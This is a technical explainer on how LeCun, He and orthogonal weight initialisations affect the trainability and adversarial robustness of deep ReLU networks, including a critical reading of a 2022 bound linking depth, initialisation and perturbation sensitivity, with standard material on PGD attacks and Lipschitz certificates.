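# Trainability and adversarial robustness of deep networks under different weight initialisations

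## What makes a deep network trainable, and what makes it robust

A deep neural network has many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. In practice, software draws the first weights at random, and the rule for that draw is the network's initialisation.

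The rule for setting a network's starting weights matters more as the network gets deeper. With a bad rule, a network of thirty layers may never learn anything. Researchers had good rules by 2015, but theory from 2022 suggests that the starting weights from those rules, which keep a deep network trainable, may also make it easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. Whether that is true depends a lot on the definitions of "trainable" and "easy to fool".

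### How signals and gradients change from layer to layer

The simplest case is a fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Write $x_0$ for the input, say the pixel values of an image. Layer $\ell$ then computes

$$h_\ell = W_\ell\, x_{\ell-1}, \qquad x_\ell = \max(0, h_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ is the layer's weight matrix. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer skips the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score. (Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each unit. The standard rules start biases at zero, so they drop out here.)

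A loss function condenses the network's errors into one number. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the weights all started out equal, they would receive identical gradients and the network could not learn (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026, *Optimal Initialization in Depth*). So the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero, usually Gaussian, and the main remaining choice is their variance, written as $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer.

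He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out what this variance does to a signal. Each entry of $h_\ell$ is a sum of $n$ products of a weight and an input. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean square of $h_\ell$ is $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean square of $x_{\ell-1}$. The values of $h_\ell$ lie symmetrically around zero, so the ReLU wipes out half of the mean square and keeps the other half. Together:

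$$\mathbb{E}[x_\ell^2] = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[x_{\ell-1}^2].$$

LeCun initialisation sets $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, a weight variance of $1/n$. This keeps the mean squared signal constant across layers without a nonlinearity, but with ReLU it halves at every layer. After 10 layers it has fallen by a factor of $2^{10}$, about 1,000, and after 50 layers by $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. He initialisation sets $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, a variance of $2/n$, which cancels this halving and keeps the mean squared signal constant at any depth.

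Gradients follow nearly the same recursion in reverse. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes them, starts from the loss, multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix in turn, and zeroes the gradient wherever the ReLU was off. If all layers have the same width, each step again multiplies the mean square by $\sigma_w^2/2$. The gradient for a single weight is the product of the signal entering that weight and the gradient arriving from the layers above. Under LeCun initialisation, the weight gradients are therefore about equally small in every layer, because early layers have a strong signal but a vanished gradient, and late layers have the reverse.

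The harm from this depends on depth. He et al. compared their rule with the older Xavier rule, whose forward version is the same as LeCun's, on convolutional networks for the ImageNet photo collection. At 22 layers both networks trained, although the one with the He rule started improving sooner. At 30 layers the network with the Xavier rule stalled completely, with vanishing gradients, while the other converged. By the recursion, the Xavier rule shrinks the mean squared signal by a factor of a few million at 22 layers and several hundred million at 30, so gradient descent can evidently still work after a lot of shrinkage, up to a point.

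### Critical initialisation and dynamical isometry

Keeping one signal at a steady size is not enough, since a classifier also has to keep different inputs apart. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, followed pairs of inputs through very wide random networks. If two inputs lie close together, each layer multiplies their squared distance, on average, by

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h)^2],$$

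where $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity. When $\chi_1$ is below one, all inputs drift towards the same internal representation and gradients vanish. When it is above one, the layers tear nearby inputs apart and gradients explode. The boundary, $\chi_1 = 1$, is the edge of chaos, and weights with that variance are a critical initialisation. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs survives, and that number goes to infinity at the edge of chaos.

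A ReLU has slope 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the other half, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$. The only critical point for ReLU is therefore $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ with zero biases (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017, *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*), and this is He initialisation. For the S-shaped function tanh, the critical settings form a curve that begins at LeCun's $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ with zero bias, so LeCun's rule suits tanh rather than ReLU.

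Criticality only controls an average. The full story is in the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs:

$$J = D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2\, D_1 W_1,$$

where $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes at layer $\ell$. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Their mean square is $\chi_1^L$, which equals one at criticality, but a mean of one is compatible with a crowd of values near zero and a few large ones. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values lie near one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, introduced it for networks without nonlinearities. Gaussian weights do not achieve it there. Orthogonal initialisation does: it makes each weight matrix a random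 rotation or reflection, times a constant, so that no direction gets special treatment. In such linear networks the number of passes over the data that learning takes no longer depends on depth.

A ReLU network cannot preserve the length of every small change to its input, a property called isometry, because ReLU zeroes about half the coordinates at every layer. For a wide ReLU network with He initialisation, the largest squared singular value is roughly $2eL$, or 5.4 times the depth, according to the formula of Pennington and colleagues. At 50 layers that is about 270, so the network stretches a small change in some direction about 16-fold, although the average squared stretch is exactly one. Orthogonal weights can bring tanh-like networks close to isometry, but not ReLU networks. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 200-layer networks, those closer to isometry learned faster with every optimiser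 tested.

Most of this theory assumes infinite width, and recent work corrects it for finite networks. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, shows that the critical weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ of a typical tanh network of width $N$ exceeds the infinite-width value, by about $8/N$ when the bias variance is 0.05, because a product of random factors that average one still shrinks in most draws. Kogler and colleagues find a similar effect for leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope for negative inputs. At width 64 with He initialisation, the typical signal shrinks by about 2 per cent per layer. The correction seems to matter little in practice at ordinary widths, since it left final accuracy unchanged within the error in Caesar's training runs. Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025), in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*,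 got a larger effect by giving the initial weights structure. They trained plain ReLU networks of up to 200 layers on MNIST by starting every layer from the same orthogonal matrix.

Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) shows that in simplified networks with these connections, gradients typically do not vanish and the best weight variance depends on depth. He initialisation, which does not account for depth, is therefore no longer generally the best choice.

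### Adversarial examples and how to measure robustness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change an image classifier's prediction by altering the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. To find one, they searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the network assign $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class. The adversarial distance of $x$ is the size of the smallest change that switches the prediction to any other class. The norm used to measure size is usually either the Euclidean length of the change ($\ell_2$) or the largest change to any single pixel ($\ell_\infty$), and results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

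These changes do far more damage than random noise. In that study, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of a small digit classifier with two hidden layers to zero on the training images. Random Gaussian noise more than four times as large caused errors on only 4.3 per cent of them. A network can be very stable on average and still perform terribly in the worst case, so it matters a great deal which of the two a theorem or an experiment concerns.

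Computing the adversarial distance exactly is hard, so most experiments run an attack of fixed size instead. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to generate training examples. It repeats the step

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y)\right).$$

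Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the correct label $y$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The attacker moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls it back to within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the attacker usually replaces the gradient with its sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step of this kind. It is a weaker attack but needs less computation.

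Robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every change up to that size. Measuring it with an attack such as PGD can overestimate it but not underestimate it. Any adversarial example PGD finds shows that the network is vulnerable at that input, but a better attack might find examples that PGD misses. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes many defences that withstood the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger or just better-tuned ones. In work on initialisation, vanishing gradients can also cause an overestimate. PGD needs usable gradients, so a network whose gradients have almost vanished can look robust only because the attack stalls.

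### Why a large input gradient proves nothing by itself

The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. It is the most tempting shortcut to a robustness measurement, since it takes one backward pass and no attack. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its closest rival. A small change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, in the worst direction, lowers the margin by about $\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla m(x)\rVert$. The prediction flips when the margin reaches zero, so the adversarial distance is roughly

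$$\frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla m(x)\rVert}.$$

A large gradient makes this number small if everything else, including the margin, stays the same. But multiplying the last layer's weights by ten also multiplies every input gradient and every margin by ten, and it doesn't change the prediction on any input, attacked or not.

If LeCun and He initialisation scale the same random draws, the resulting networks differ only in the size of their weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor, so after $L$ layers the He network's scores are exactly $2^{L/2}$ times the LeCun network's. At 50 layers, its input gradients and margins are both about 34 million times larger, so the two untrained networks have the same adversarial distance at every input. Any difference in robustness between the two rules in this setting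 must therefore arise during training.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that a training method can increase the margin without moving the decision boundary further from the data, for example when the scores vary rapidly near the boundary.

Another problem with the input gradient is that it describes only one point. Singh and Singh (2026), in *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks*, show that critical initialisation keeps the variance of the first derivative constant with depth while the variance of the second derivative grows in proportion to depth. The slope at a point therefore becomes a poorer guide to the slope nearby as these networks get deeper. The networks are smooth, untrained and have a single input, which makes them very different from an image classifier.

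The Lipschitz constant deals with this by covering all points at once. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If the scores have Lipschitz constant $K$ in the Euclidean norm, then no change smaller than

$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

can alter the prediction at $x$. This is a proof and not an estimate, and it is the basis of certified robustness. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10, for instance, the guaranteed radius is 0.14. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) repeats the common expectation that networks with smaller constants resist attacks better. The guarantee only runs one way, though. A small constant with a decent margin rules adversarial examples out, while a large constant does not establish that any exist near a given image.

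In practice, nobody knows the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network. An easily computed upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, where the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its matrix. This bound can grow exponentially with depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes, and Brau and colleagues call it typically far too pessimistic. For example, a wide square Gaussian matrix with He scaling has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so ten layers give a bound of about 33,000, while the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian at a typical input is about 7. The gap arises because the bound assumes that the worst direction coming out of each layer is also the worst direction going into the next, and in a random network these hardly ever line up.

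### Why a trade-off is plausible

To first order, a small change $\delta$ to a network's input changes its output by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the product of the layer matrices. Backpropagation carries the loss gradient $g$ from the output to the input as $J^\top g$. Because $J$ and $J^\top$ have the same singular values, if $J$ shrinks every vector to almost nothing, it suppresses both adversarial perturbations and the training signal. If $J$ preserves the lengths of vectors, both pass through at full size.

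Caesar shows that at initialisation, the squared size of a gradient with a random direction at the output has the same distribution, over random networks of any width, as the squared distance between two nearby inputs. A trade-off between trainability and robustness therefore seems nearly unavoidable, because the weight variance that lets gradients reach the first layer also lets perturbations reach the last. Zhu and colleagues derived bounds from this intuition in 2022.

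However, the argument has gaps, because training needs gradients of a reasonable size on average, whereas an attacker picks the direction that changes the output most. If a network's mean squared singular value is one, its largest singular value is at least one, and it equals one only under dynamical isometry, when all the singular values equal one. So moving from Gaussian to orthogonal weights in a linear network both speeds up learning and reduces the worst-case amplification. Massucco and colleagues list several lines of work that use orthogonality to control the Lipschitz constant for robustness.

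The argument also leaves out the margin, which grows along with the gradient in the LeCun and He example. And it describes networks with random weights, while people want to protect trained networks. Training could amplify an initial difference, erase it, or create a new one.

### What "easier to optimise" can mean

In the argument above, "trainable" meant that gradients neither vanish nor explode on their way to the first layer. This is close to a yes-or-no property. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the 30-layer network initialised with the older rule did not have it, and more training did not help.

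Networks that all train can still converge at different speeds. Caesar trained 32-layer tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST. With LeCun's rule they took 257 steps on average to reach 85 per cent training accuracy. With a rule that combines a well-chosen point on the critical line, a rescaled first layer and the finite-width correction, they took 159. After two passes over the data, the test accuracies were 94.4 and 95.2 per cent respectively, so most of the benefit was speed. A difference in speed complicates robustness comparisons, because after the same number of steps the faster network has effectively been trained more.

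Some theoretical results rely on lazy training, a regime in which the weights barely need to move from their starting values, so the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) describes the infinite-width version, in which the starting weights determine which patterns gradient descent learns quickly and which it learns slowly. Lazy training makes convergence much easier to prove, but it does not stop gradients from vanishing in deep networks and does not necessarily make training faster.

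## LeCun and He initialisation compared in deep ReLU networks

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct claim of a trade-off between robustness and trainability. It derives an upper bound on how much small input changes affect a deep ReLU network's output after lazy training. As depth increases, the bound shrinks exponentially with LeCun initialisation and grows with He initialisation. LeCun initialisation also makes deep ReLU networks hard to train, so greater robustness seems to mean worse trainability. But much of the difference between the two initialisations arises because the measure doesn't account for the size of the network's scores.

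### Average sensitivity

Take an input $x$ from the data, a random draw of the starting weights $W$, and a random perturbation $\delta$ that is uniformly distributed in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. With $J(x)$ for the input-output Jacobian at $x$, the average sensitivity is

$$\mathcal{P}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\delta,\,W}\,\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert_2 .$$

This quantity is, to first order, how far the scores move when a little random noise is added to a typical image. Zhu and colleagues call it "perturbation stability", which is confusing because a larger value means a less stable network. They prefer it to the Lipschitz constant because the Lipschitz constant depends only on the worst case, not on how the network behaves across the dataset.

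An attacker picks the worst $\delta$ rather than a random one. For a network with 784 inputs (the pixels of an MNIST digit) and 10 outputs, the Jacobian at any single image has rank at most 10, so the worst perturbation moves the scores between about 9 and 28 times as far as typical random noise of the same length. Two networks can therefore rank differently under worst-case and random perturbations only if their average sensitivities at that image are within a factor of about three of each other. This factor is small compared with the exponential differences in the theorem.

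More seriously, average sensitivity leaves out the margin. It measures how far the scores move, but not whether they move far enough to change the prediction. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage because it keeps the measure separate from how well the network has learned. But it also means that shrinking a network's outputs lowers its average sensitivity.

### The bound and its three cases

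The theorem concerns a fully connected ReLU network without biases. It has $L$ weight matrices, $d$ inputs, $m$ units in every hidden layer and $o$ outputs, and every input vector has length one. The starting weights are Gaussian, with standard deviation $\beta_1$ in the first layer, $\beta_L$ in the last and $\beta$ in all the layers between. Let $\gamma = \beta/\sqrt{2/m}$, the ratio of $\beta$ to its value under He initialisation. Then, for small $\varepsilon$, Theorem 1 gives

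$$\frac{\mathcal{P}(f,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} \;\lesssim\; \beta_1\beta_L\left(L^{3/2}\,m\,e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{m\,o}\right)\gamma^{L-2}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and the theorem does not supply the constant.

The proof writes the trained network's Jacobian as the Jacobian before training plus the change that training makes to it. The Jacobian before training produces the $\sqrt{mo}$ term, which follows from the layer-by-layer recursion for signals. The first layer multiplies the expected squared length of a perturbation by $m\beta_1^2/2$, each of the $L-2$ middle layers multiplies it by $\gamma^2$, and the last layer by $o\beta_L^2$. The square root of the product gives the $\sqrt{mo}$ term with its prefactors.

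The other expression in the brackets, $L^{3/2}\,m\,e^{-m/L^3}$, is the training term. For this term, Zhu and colleagues use a lemma from Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's convergence proof for wide networks. The lemma bounds how much the Jacobian can change if every weight matrix moves only a little, as in lazy training.

Zhu and colleagues apply the bound to three choices of the starting weights. Besides the LeCun and He rules, they include what they call neural tangent kernel initialisation, after the kernel that describes how infinitely wide networks learn in the lazy regime. Its hidden layers match He's, but its first and last layers have different variances. Substituting the standard deviations gives the following bounds, again without constants:

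| Initialisation | $\beta_1$ | $\beta$ | $\beta_L$ | Bound on $\mathcal{P}/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $\sqrt{1/d}$ | $\sqrt{1/m}$ | $\sqrt{1/m}$ | $\left(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\right)2^{-(L-2)/2}$ |
| He | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ |
| Neural tangent kernel | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | $\sqrt{1/o}$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$ |

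LeCun's rule has $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so each extra layer multiplies the bound by 0.71. In a deep enough network, this decay outweighs the polynomial growth of the training term, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more robust with LeCun weights. The other two rules have $\gamma = 1$, so nothing offsets the training term. That term grows like $L^{3/2}$ at large depth, so robustness worsens polynomially with depth. Starting weights larger than He's would make $\gamma$ greater than one, and the bound would worsen exponentially with depth.

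The authors also write that the shrinking signal makes a deep LeCun network difficult to train, and that the choice of depth is therefore a trade-off between robustness and ease of training.

### When depth makes the He bound worse

Under He initialisation the starting term is $\sqrt{o/d}$ at every depth, so only the training term can make the bound worse as depth increases. The factor $e^{-m/L^3}$ keeps that term close to zero until the cube of the depth approaches the width. The next table evaluates the formulas for 784 inputs, width 1,000 and 10 outputs. The theorem leaves out the constants, so the numbers show only the shape of the bound and are not predictions for a real network.

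| Depth $L$ | $L^3$ | He bound | LeCun bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 125 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 13 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 89 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 27,000 | 179 | 0.011 |

Between 5 and 10 layers the He bound grows 113-fold, although a pure $L^{3/2}$ law would give a factor of 2.8. The polynomial rate only sets in at greater depth, after the exponential factor has switched the training term on. (The neural tangent kernel bound is always $\sqrt{d/o}$, or 8.9, times the He bound, so it has the same shape.)

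In the LeCun column, the bound falls up to about 5 layers, rises 20-fold by 10 layers as the same training term takes effect, and falls steadily only after about 11 layers. For networks of ordinary depth and this width, it therefore does not support the claim that depth improves robustness under LeCun initialisation, although it is smaller than the He bound at each depth.

The training term also depends on the weakest part of the proof, a borrowed lemma that requires a width of at least order $dL^3$. For 784 inputs and 10 layers, that is 784,000 if the hidden constant is one. The penalty in the table appears near a width of $L^3$, far below that minimum.

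The exponential factor also has a problem. The proof bounds the probability that training changes the Jacobian by more than $t$, then integrates this bound over all $t \geq 0$. At $t = 0$ the bound is about $e^{-m/L^3}$. This would mean that training a wide network almost never changes its Jacobian, which can't be right for a network that learns anything. Under He initialisation, the inequality only follows from the lemma when $t$ is above roughly $\sqrt{2m/d}$. If the proof bounded the probability by 1 for smaller $t$, the integral would include a term of that order, which grows with width instead of vanishing. The factor $\gamma^{L-2}$ doesn't depend on this step, so the gap between the LeCun and He bounds remains, but the claim that He networks become more sensitive with depth has to rely on experiments.

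### Earlier bounds for wide and deep networks

Two earlier results are less favourable to width. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) bounded the gradient of the loss at every point within $\varepsilon$ of an input, which is a local worst case rather than an average. Their bound is of order $\sqrt{mL}$, so it grows with both width and depth. The proof again adds a contribution from the starting weights to one from training, and the training contribution is the smaller of the two only in extremely wide networks. As Zhu and colleagues state the condition, $m/(\log m)^6$ must be at least $L^{12}$, which is about 244 million for five layers.

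Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with independent Gaussian weights by a product over layers,

$$\prod_{j=1}^{L}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. This is the pessimistic product of spectral norms again. With equal widths, each He layer contributes a factor of $2\sqrt2$, about 2.8, and each LeCun layer a factor of 2. So by this bound depth is exponentially harmful under both rules, while the bound of Zhu and colleagues has it exponentially helpful under one of them. The two results don't contradict each other, because an upper bound that grows with depth does not prove that sensitivity grows. Nor does one that is loose at every depth reveal which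 of two networks is the more sensitive.

Zhu and colleagues converted both earlier results to their own measure for neural tangent kernel initialisation. At width 1,000 with 10 outputs, and with every hidden constant set to one, the formulas give:

| Bound | 5 layers | 10 layers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.04 | 117 | 113-fold |
| Wu and colleagues | 728 | 2,728 | 3.7-fold |
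| Huang and colleagues | 1,012 | 183,000 | 181-fold |

Because the constants are missing, only the growth within a row is meaningful. Zhu and colleagues describe their estimate as tighter in depth than the other two, and for very deep networks its $L^{3/2}$ growth is slower than the $L^2$ growth of the converted bound of Wu and colleagues. In the range that the experiments cover, however, their estimate grows much faster. None of the three has a matching lower bound. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) notes that other bounds for the lazy regime also lack matching lower bounds, and supplies lower bounds for untrained networks.

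Both earlier papers also trained networks, and their measurements show that sensitivity is not a reliable measure of robustness. Wu and colleagues were the first to use the term "perturbation stability". In their usage it means the share of images whose prediction an attack cannot change, so larger is better. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a form of adversarial training. When they made the network ten times wider at the same training settings, this share fell from 69.3 to 67.3 per cent, but robust accuracy rose from 47.8 to 54.2 per cent because the wider network classified many more unperturbed images correctly.

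Huang and colleagues trained 125 residual networks adversarially, varying the depth of each of three stages. Removing layers from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the first stage reduced that stage's measured Lipschitz constant but not the whole network's. A formula that represents depth as a single number cannot capture these differences between stages.

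### One classifier at two scales

Before training, bias-free ReLU networks with LeCun and He initialisation are equally robust to adversarial perturbations. With the same random draw, their scores differ only by the factor $2^{L/2}$, so the adversarial distance is the same at every input. Their average sensitivity still differs by that factor, which is 32 at 10 layers. This matches the gap between the LeCun and He rows of the first table after restoring a factor of 2 that the table drops as a constant. Neural tangent kernel initialisation also multiplies whole layers of the He network by positive numbers, so all three rows describe the same classifiers before training.

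Dividing by the size of the scores removes the difference. By the recursion behind the starting term, each layer treats the input and a small perturbation alike on average. Noise with a tenth of the input's length changes the output by about a tenth of the output's length, whether the weights follow LeCun's rule or He's, and at any depth. By this relative measure, depth neither helps nor hurts the untrained network. (This concerns random noise only, since the stretch in the worst direction does grow with depth.)

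That leaves training as the only source of a real difference in robustness, and a lemma in the proof of Zhu and colleagues shows how it could produce one. Here the lemma implies that a LeCun network trained with learning rate $\eta$ computes the same function throughout training as a network that starts from He weights, has its output multiplied by a fixed $2^{-L/2}$, and trains with learning rate $2\eta$. The LeCun network therefore differs from an ordinary He network only in that multiplier and the doubled learning rate. The multiplier doesn't change the initial decision boundary, but it does change the loss. Scores close to zero give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so training has to enlarge them before the loss can become small.

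This also limits how long the exponential advantage can last. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(x) = J(x)\,x$ holds exactly, because the network is linear around $x$ with no constant term. If training succeeds under the squared loss of the theorem's setting, with labels coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the output at a training image of length one also has length one. $J(x)$ therefore preserves the length of $x$, which means it must also respond to random noise. With 784 inputs, the average sensitivity at that image is at least about $0.028\,\varepsilon$, whatever the depth or the initialisation.

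The LeCun bound falls below any fixed floor once the network is deep enough. With the hidden constant set to one, it is below this floor by 30 layers. Once below the floor, the bound can only hold for networks that have not fitted their training data. The supposed trade-off is then close to a tautology, because an output that is nearly zero everywhere changes little when the input changes.

### Experiments on trained networks

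At moderate depth the two initialisations could still differ, and here the experiments matter more than the bound. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on MNIST, at eleven widths from 16 to 16,384. They trained each network for 50 epochs (passes over the data) by stochastic gradient descent with a starting learning rate of 0.001, then plotted average sensitivity against width and depth.

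Sensitivity increased with depth under He initialisation but decreased under LeCun initialisation. At all five depths, sensitivity first rose with width and then fell, as the formula predicts, although the predicted position of the peak is approximate at best. The training term is largest at $m = L^3/2$, which is a width of 4 for two layers. All the trained networks were wider than this, yet the two-layer curve also rose before it fell. An unknown constant in the exponent could explain the shift.

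These results are in the direction the theorem predicts, but they can't show that LeCun networks are more robust. The comparison included no attack, and the plots show sensitivity without the margins needed to convert it into an approximate adversarial distance. A 10-layer LeCun network starts with scores 32 times smaller than those of the matching He network, so its lower sensitivity after training could simply be left over from that initial difference.

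Unequal training is another possible explanation. At initialisation, the derivative of the output with respect to any weight is about 23 times smaller in the 10-layer LeCun network than in the He network, and both used the same learning rate. The LeCun networks may therefore have been further from fitting the data after 50 epochs. Zhu and colleagues found that loss and accuracy barely changed between epochs 50 and 200 in one 4-layer and one 8-layer network, but their schedule had cut the learning rate at least a hundredfold by epoch 50. If the longer runs continued on that schedule, the curves would have flattened whether or not the networks had finished learning.

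The experiments also do not test the other half of the trade-off. A ten-layer network is shallow enough to train despite shrinking signals; in the ImageNet experiments of He and colleagues, even a 22-layer network with the older Xavier rule converged. Observing a trade-off would require measuring both accuracy and robustness in networks deep enough to be difficult to train with LeCun initialisation. Zhu and colleagues verified the lazy-training assumption in two-layer networks with He weights, where the relative movement of the weights was small and decreased as width increased, but they did not verify it in deep LeCun networks, where it matters most.

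Their additional experiments extend the He result to other architectures but don't compare LeCun with He. In convolutional networks with 4 to 10 layers, sensitivity differed much more between depths than in fully connected networks. A 34-layer residual network was more sensitive than an 18-layer one, and sensitivity rose and fell only faintly across widths. The theorem doesn't cover the skip connections of residual networks, so the agreement there is only qualitative. With neural tangent kernel initialisation, fully connected networks gave curves much like those for He, except at two layers.

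Other researchers have used real attacks, at least to study the effect of width. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths and a fixed depth. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one without gradients. They also checked for known ways that gradient attacks fail and found no sign of them. Wider networks made fewer errors under attack in all three families. This supports the part of the theorem in which extra width eventually helps, and goes against a simple reading of the bounds that grow like $\sqrt m$.

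The same study shows that an upper bound can be far from the quantity of interest. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant did not fall meaningfully as the networks became wider and more robust. Gupta and colleagues also made a lower estimate from the largest Jacobian norms they found near test images, and it tracked robust accuracy in the fully connected and residual networks. But they varied neither depth nor initialisation, so their attacks do not settle the dispute over LeCun and He initialisation.

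The scale of the starting weights could also affect a trained network in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that training leaves the first-layer weights unchanged in directions that the data never occupy, so smaller starting weights give a smaller gradient in those directions. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives an upper bound on a trained network's vulnerability that depends on the initial weight norm and the number of training epochs.

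## How vulnerable networks are before any training

With the same random draw, LeCun and He initialisation give a ReLU network the same decision boundary, so neither is more robust than the other before training. Either network is still vulnerable at the start of training if the random weights that keep signals at a steady size already put a decision boundary close to almost every image.

### Vulnerability grows with the number of pixels

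*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) measures vulnerability by how much an attack raises the loss. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, then to first order the best attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries, because the attacker can give each pixel's change the same sign as its gradient entry.

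A single unit connected to $d$ pixels shows why the number of pixels matters. Standard initialisation gives its weights a variance of about $1/d$, so a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt d$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the output by about $d \times \varepsilon/\sqrt d = \varepsilon\sqrt d$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and move it by only about $\varepsilon$. (An earlier estimate by Goodfellow and colleagues had the effect growing in proportion to $d$, because it left out that weights shrink as $d$ grows.)

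The same holds for deep networks. The derivative of a class score $f$ with respect to pixel $i$ is a sum over all the paths through the network from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. The weights are independent with mean zero, so products of two different paths average out of the expected square. In what remains, a unit with $n_p$ inputs contributes its weight variance, $2/n_p$ under He initialisation, times the probability of one half that it is on:

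$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}\right] = \sum_{\text{paths from } i}\;\prod_{p\,\in\,\text{path}} \frac{1}{n_p}.$$

Each product is also the probability of a random walk that starts at the score and moves backwards, choosing uniformly among the current unit's inputs at each step. Every walk ends at some pixel, so the probabilities of all the walks sum to one. The expected squared length of the gradient is therefore one, however the layers are arranged. If the arrangement treats all pixels alike, each pixel contributes $1/d$.

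The Euclidean length of the gradient does not grow with image size, so the factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the attacker's budget. A change of $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ pixels has Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the budget for Euclidean attacks grow at the same rate. That seems reasonable if the aim is to keep the change equally hard to see at every resolution. With a fixed Euclidean budget, the factor $\sqrt d$ would disappear.

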